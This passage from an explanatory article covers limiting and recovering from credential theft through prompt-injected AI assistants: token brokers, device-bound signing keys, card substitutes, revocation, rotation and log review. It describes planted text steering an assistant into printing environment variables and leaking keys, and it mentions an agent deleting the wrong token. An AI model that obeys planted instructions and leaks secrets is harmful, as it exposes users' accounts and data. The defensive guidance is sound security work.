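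A limit of one record a second would reduce the theft to 600 records, but it would also make the weekly report take more than two hours. A limit on the total number of records would not help, because the assistant needs all of them for its normal work.

A token's short lifetime also protects less if the attacker can get another token, either by continuing to steer the assistant or by using a stolen refresh token. A broker should therefore keep the refresh token and give the assistant at most the short-lived access token. Kenney and colleagues also recommend separate identities for reading and writing, access tied to the individual user instead of a shared administrator, and tokens restricted to one service where possible.

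Binding a token to a device stops a thief from using it elsewhere, because the service also requires each request to be signed with the device's private key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes this for assistants, with a separate key held in hardware for each service. Trusted software, not the assistant, determines which site each key is for, as a browser does with a passkey.

Even so, an assistant on the right device could ask for a signature on a harmful request. The proposal is meant to prevent this with limits that a person signs in advance and approvals for individual actions. It would work alongside OAuth and MCP, but services would have to check the signatures, so a user can't adopt it alone. Frequent approvals would also bring back the problem of people agreeing without reading.

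OpenAI similarly limits the value of stolen data in card payments. According to its Filipino release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), ChatGPT Wallet gives the shop a substitute for the card number after the user approves the purchase, and neither the assistant nor the shop sees the real number. Someone who stole the substitute would not learn the card number.

### After a credential leaks

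Anyone who suspects that a credential has leaked should cancel it immediately, as OpenAI advises, without waiting for proof that somebody has used it. Kenney and colleagues cite earlier research that found many keys still worked long after developers had published them on GitHub. A secret scanner can warn of a leak, but a person or program still has to act on the warning.

The owner first has to work out which credentials the assistant could reach. If it printed all of a computer's environment variables, every key among them is suspect, even if the attacker seems to have wanted only one. If it had access to an inbox, the owner should also check accounts that allow password resets by email.

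Cancelling a key immediately may interrupt a service that uses it. Ines could keep her website running by creating the new map key first, at the risk of a few more charges from the thief. The cooperative should cancel its administrator key at once, because a thief could do far more damage in the time it takes to replace the key than a short interruption would. It should then try the old key to confirm that it no longer works. Cline now makes this check, having once deleted the wrong npm token.

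Changing a password may not end open sessions or revoke access that the user has granted to an application, so the user has to do both separately. This includes ending any session that a thief opened with a stolen one-time code, since such a session may last for weeks.

The replacement key should have fewer permissions and expire sooner if the work allows it. A broker makes replacement easier because the owner updates the key in one place instead of finding every .env file that contains the old one. Before using the new key, the owner needs to remove the planted text, including any copy in the assistant's memory, and close the route through which the old key leaked. Otherwise, the same attack may steal the new one.

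The owner should then check the service's own records from the earliest time the credential could have leaked until it was cancelled. Unfamiliar locations, large downloads and requests at odd hours may show that a thief used it. New keys, accounts, forwarding rules and application approvals need particular attention because they can keep working after the original credential stops.

A broker's log shows the requests that went through the broker, including any that a prompt-injected assistant made with permission, but not requests that a thief sends directly to the service with a stolen key. If the service keeps no record of its own, the owner can't rule out misuse and should treat any data the credential could reach as exposed.
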